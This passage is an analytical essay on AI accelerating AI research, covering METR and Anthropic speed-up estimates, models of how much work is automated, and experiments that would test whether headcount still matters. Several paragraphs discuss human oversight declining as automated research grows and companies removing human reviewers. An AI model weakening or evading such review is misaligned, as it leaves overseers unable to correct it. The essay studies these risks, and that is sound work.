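*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli suggests that extra experiment compute explains much of it, which could still be right because a company can run more experiments without making its training runs grow faster. Hiring is a less plausible explanation because, with p at 0.3, doubling the pace through headcount alone would take about ten times as many researchers.

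Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the result did not simply confirm the investigators' expectations. Anthropic's own estimate was also close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while figures in the private version implied 1.97 on one indicator.

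The automated share implied by a doubling in pace varies widely between models. Doubling the pace takes ten times as much labour if AI works like additional people (p = 0.3), and four times as much if it works like faster people (α = 0.5). The table shows the automated share each case would need if AI caused the whole doubling.

| How well other tasks make up for the human ones | f if AI acts like more people | f if AI acts like faster people |
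|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0 | at least 90% | at least 75% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | at least 68% | at least 50% |
| Elasticity 1, AI able to do 100 times the staff's work | 50% | 30% |
| Elasticity 1, AI able to do 1,000 times the staff's work | 33% | 20% |

Anthropic's 26% would fit the bottom rows if it were a good measure of f. We can't tell from the speed-up alone whether AI does a fifth of the research with weak bottlenecks or nine tenths with strong ones. The two cases have opposite implications for hiring, because in the top row people are still as much of a constraint as they ever were.

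Lorica reports that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A human bottleneck might also have little effect until AI has taken over more of the other work.

### What people still supply

Choosing what to work on is the human contribution that researchers most often expect to last. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical. A professor disagreed, describing much of AI research as an enormous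 search through design decisions, which a machine with enough compute could carry out.

Anthropic has since tested this ability directly by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's success rate as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The gain suggests that people will not keep their advantage in judging small steps. But people are more likely to choose badly at difficult points than elsewhere, and picking the next experiment is easier than deciding which research programme deserves a year of work. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for generating research ideas or leading research. They warn that evidence on these abilities may appear only shortly before full automation.

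AI already does part of the work of judging results. Developers use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, a practice Toner and colleagues call "LLM-as-a-judge". One interviewee at a frontier company thought this ability was decisive, because human time would stop being a major constraint on progress once a model could reliably evaluate its own answers. Sceptics reply that grading works where someone can specify a correct answer, and that much research has no such answer.

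METR's evidence does not settle this dispute. In a separate report on 20 November 2026, METR found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. On new tasks with checkable answers, the models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. In 2025, an interviewee named 40 hours as a milestone and thought it might be five doublings away. It is now less than one doubling away, so the expectation that AI would stall on long tasks has already been wrong once. Tasks with vague goals, which depend on context and on other people, are still much harder to test.

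Supervision takes up more human time as AI produces more. The Decoder reports that human code review is Anthropic's new bottleneck. Field and colleagues interviewed a Chinese professor who expected this stage to be short, because "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Toner and colleagues also expect oversight to decline, because automated research would produce fewer results that people can understand and leave less time to review them.

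AI research may also need data and feedback from outside the laboratory. Data came up as a limit in five of the interviews, and one participant said it determines how far self-improvement can go. But frontier companies can easily collect data on their own research, so Toner and colleagues think it conceivable that a company could fully automate AI research and still lack the data to make its systems useful in other industries. They mention OpenAI engineers who worked directly with farmers in Iowa. Such a shortage would be a reason to involve farmers, doctors and customers in AI development, but not to employ more AI researchers.

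These opinions all date from 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The interviewees were also a selected group, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff know more about unreleased systems, but they also tend to have believed in rapid progress before they joined.

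### Work that people keep by choice

People may keep doing some research work even when AI can do it. The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which AI makes a company of 100 people as productive as one of 10,000 or 100,000, and people still decide its direction. In a 2024 statement, an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval.

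Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that no human review is needed. If a company requires it, even a few reviewers can delay research. Ten reviewers with the authority to stop a project could affect its pace more than a thousand additional researchers.

People still do some research work because AI can't do it, and some because companies choose to keep people involved. A company could end the second kind by changing its policy, which could happen much faster than AI improves. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as quickly as they can, even if they dislike losing oversight. Field and colleagues found that researchers were divided over fixed limits on automated research, but almost all favoured transparency. Transparency would let outsiders see when a company removed its human reviewers but would not prevent it from doing so.

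Anthropic may still need people to review code for technical reasons, because they find serious errors that AI reviewers miss. If AI reviewers are just as good, the company keeps people because it wants someone to be accountable. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning some changes to human reviewers and others to AI reviewers, then counting the faults that turn up later.

### Measurements that would separate the views

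The most direct test of whether headcount still matters would vary the number of people on a research team while keeping its AI agents and compute the same. A company could give many teams the same research problem, remove three quarters of the people from a randomly chosen half of the teams, and compare progress after a few months. Trammell's proposed experiment varies the number of agents instead.

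If AI does 90% of the tasks and p is 0.3, the smaller teams would be about 4% slower with an elasticity of 1 and about 34% slower with an elasticity of zero. If the results of otherwise identical teams typically differ by 30%, reliably distinguishing these predictions would take about 16 teams of each size, or about 50 of each if the company removed only half of the people. Every team keeps its AI, so the design also avoids a problem METR has had in its own trials, where developers were too unwilling to work without AI for a randomised comparison.

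If the smaller teams slowed only slightly, that would not by itself show that AI had replaced the missing people, because headcount also has little effect when compute is the bottleneck. To test this, the company could halve the experiment compute of another set of teams while keeping all their people. If those teams slowed sharply and the smaller teams did not, compute would be the better explanation. The company could also remove the most experienced members from some teams and the same number of people at random from others. The first group might slow much more, which would show that judgement matters more than headcount.

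In Kwa's calculation, coding falls from half of a researcher's time to 17% if the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 0.5, stays at half if it is 1, and rises to 83% if it is 2. Anthropic could tell which case applies by using its own records of how researchers spend their time, which would be easier than running an experiment.

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking other signs inside companies, such as how much they spend on people and on AI agents, how large the tasks they delegate are, and whether they dismiss junior engineers while hiring research scientists. They caution that hiring is a late signal, because AI could sideline people before a company changes whom it employs. They also found that both optimists and sceptics could explain away contrary evidence. Someone who expects an explosion can call a bottleneck temporary, and someone who expects a plateau can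 say AI has automated only the easy tasks. The team experiment would be more persuasive if both sides wrote down beforehand how much slower they expected the smaller teams to be.
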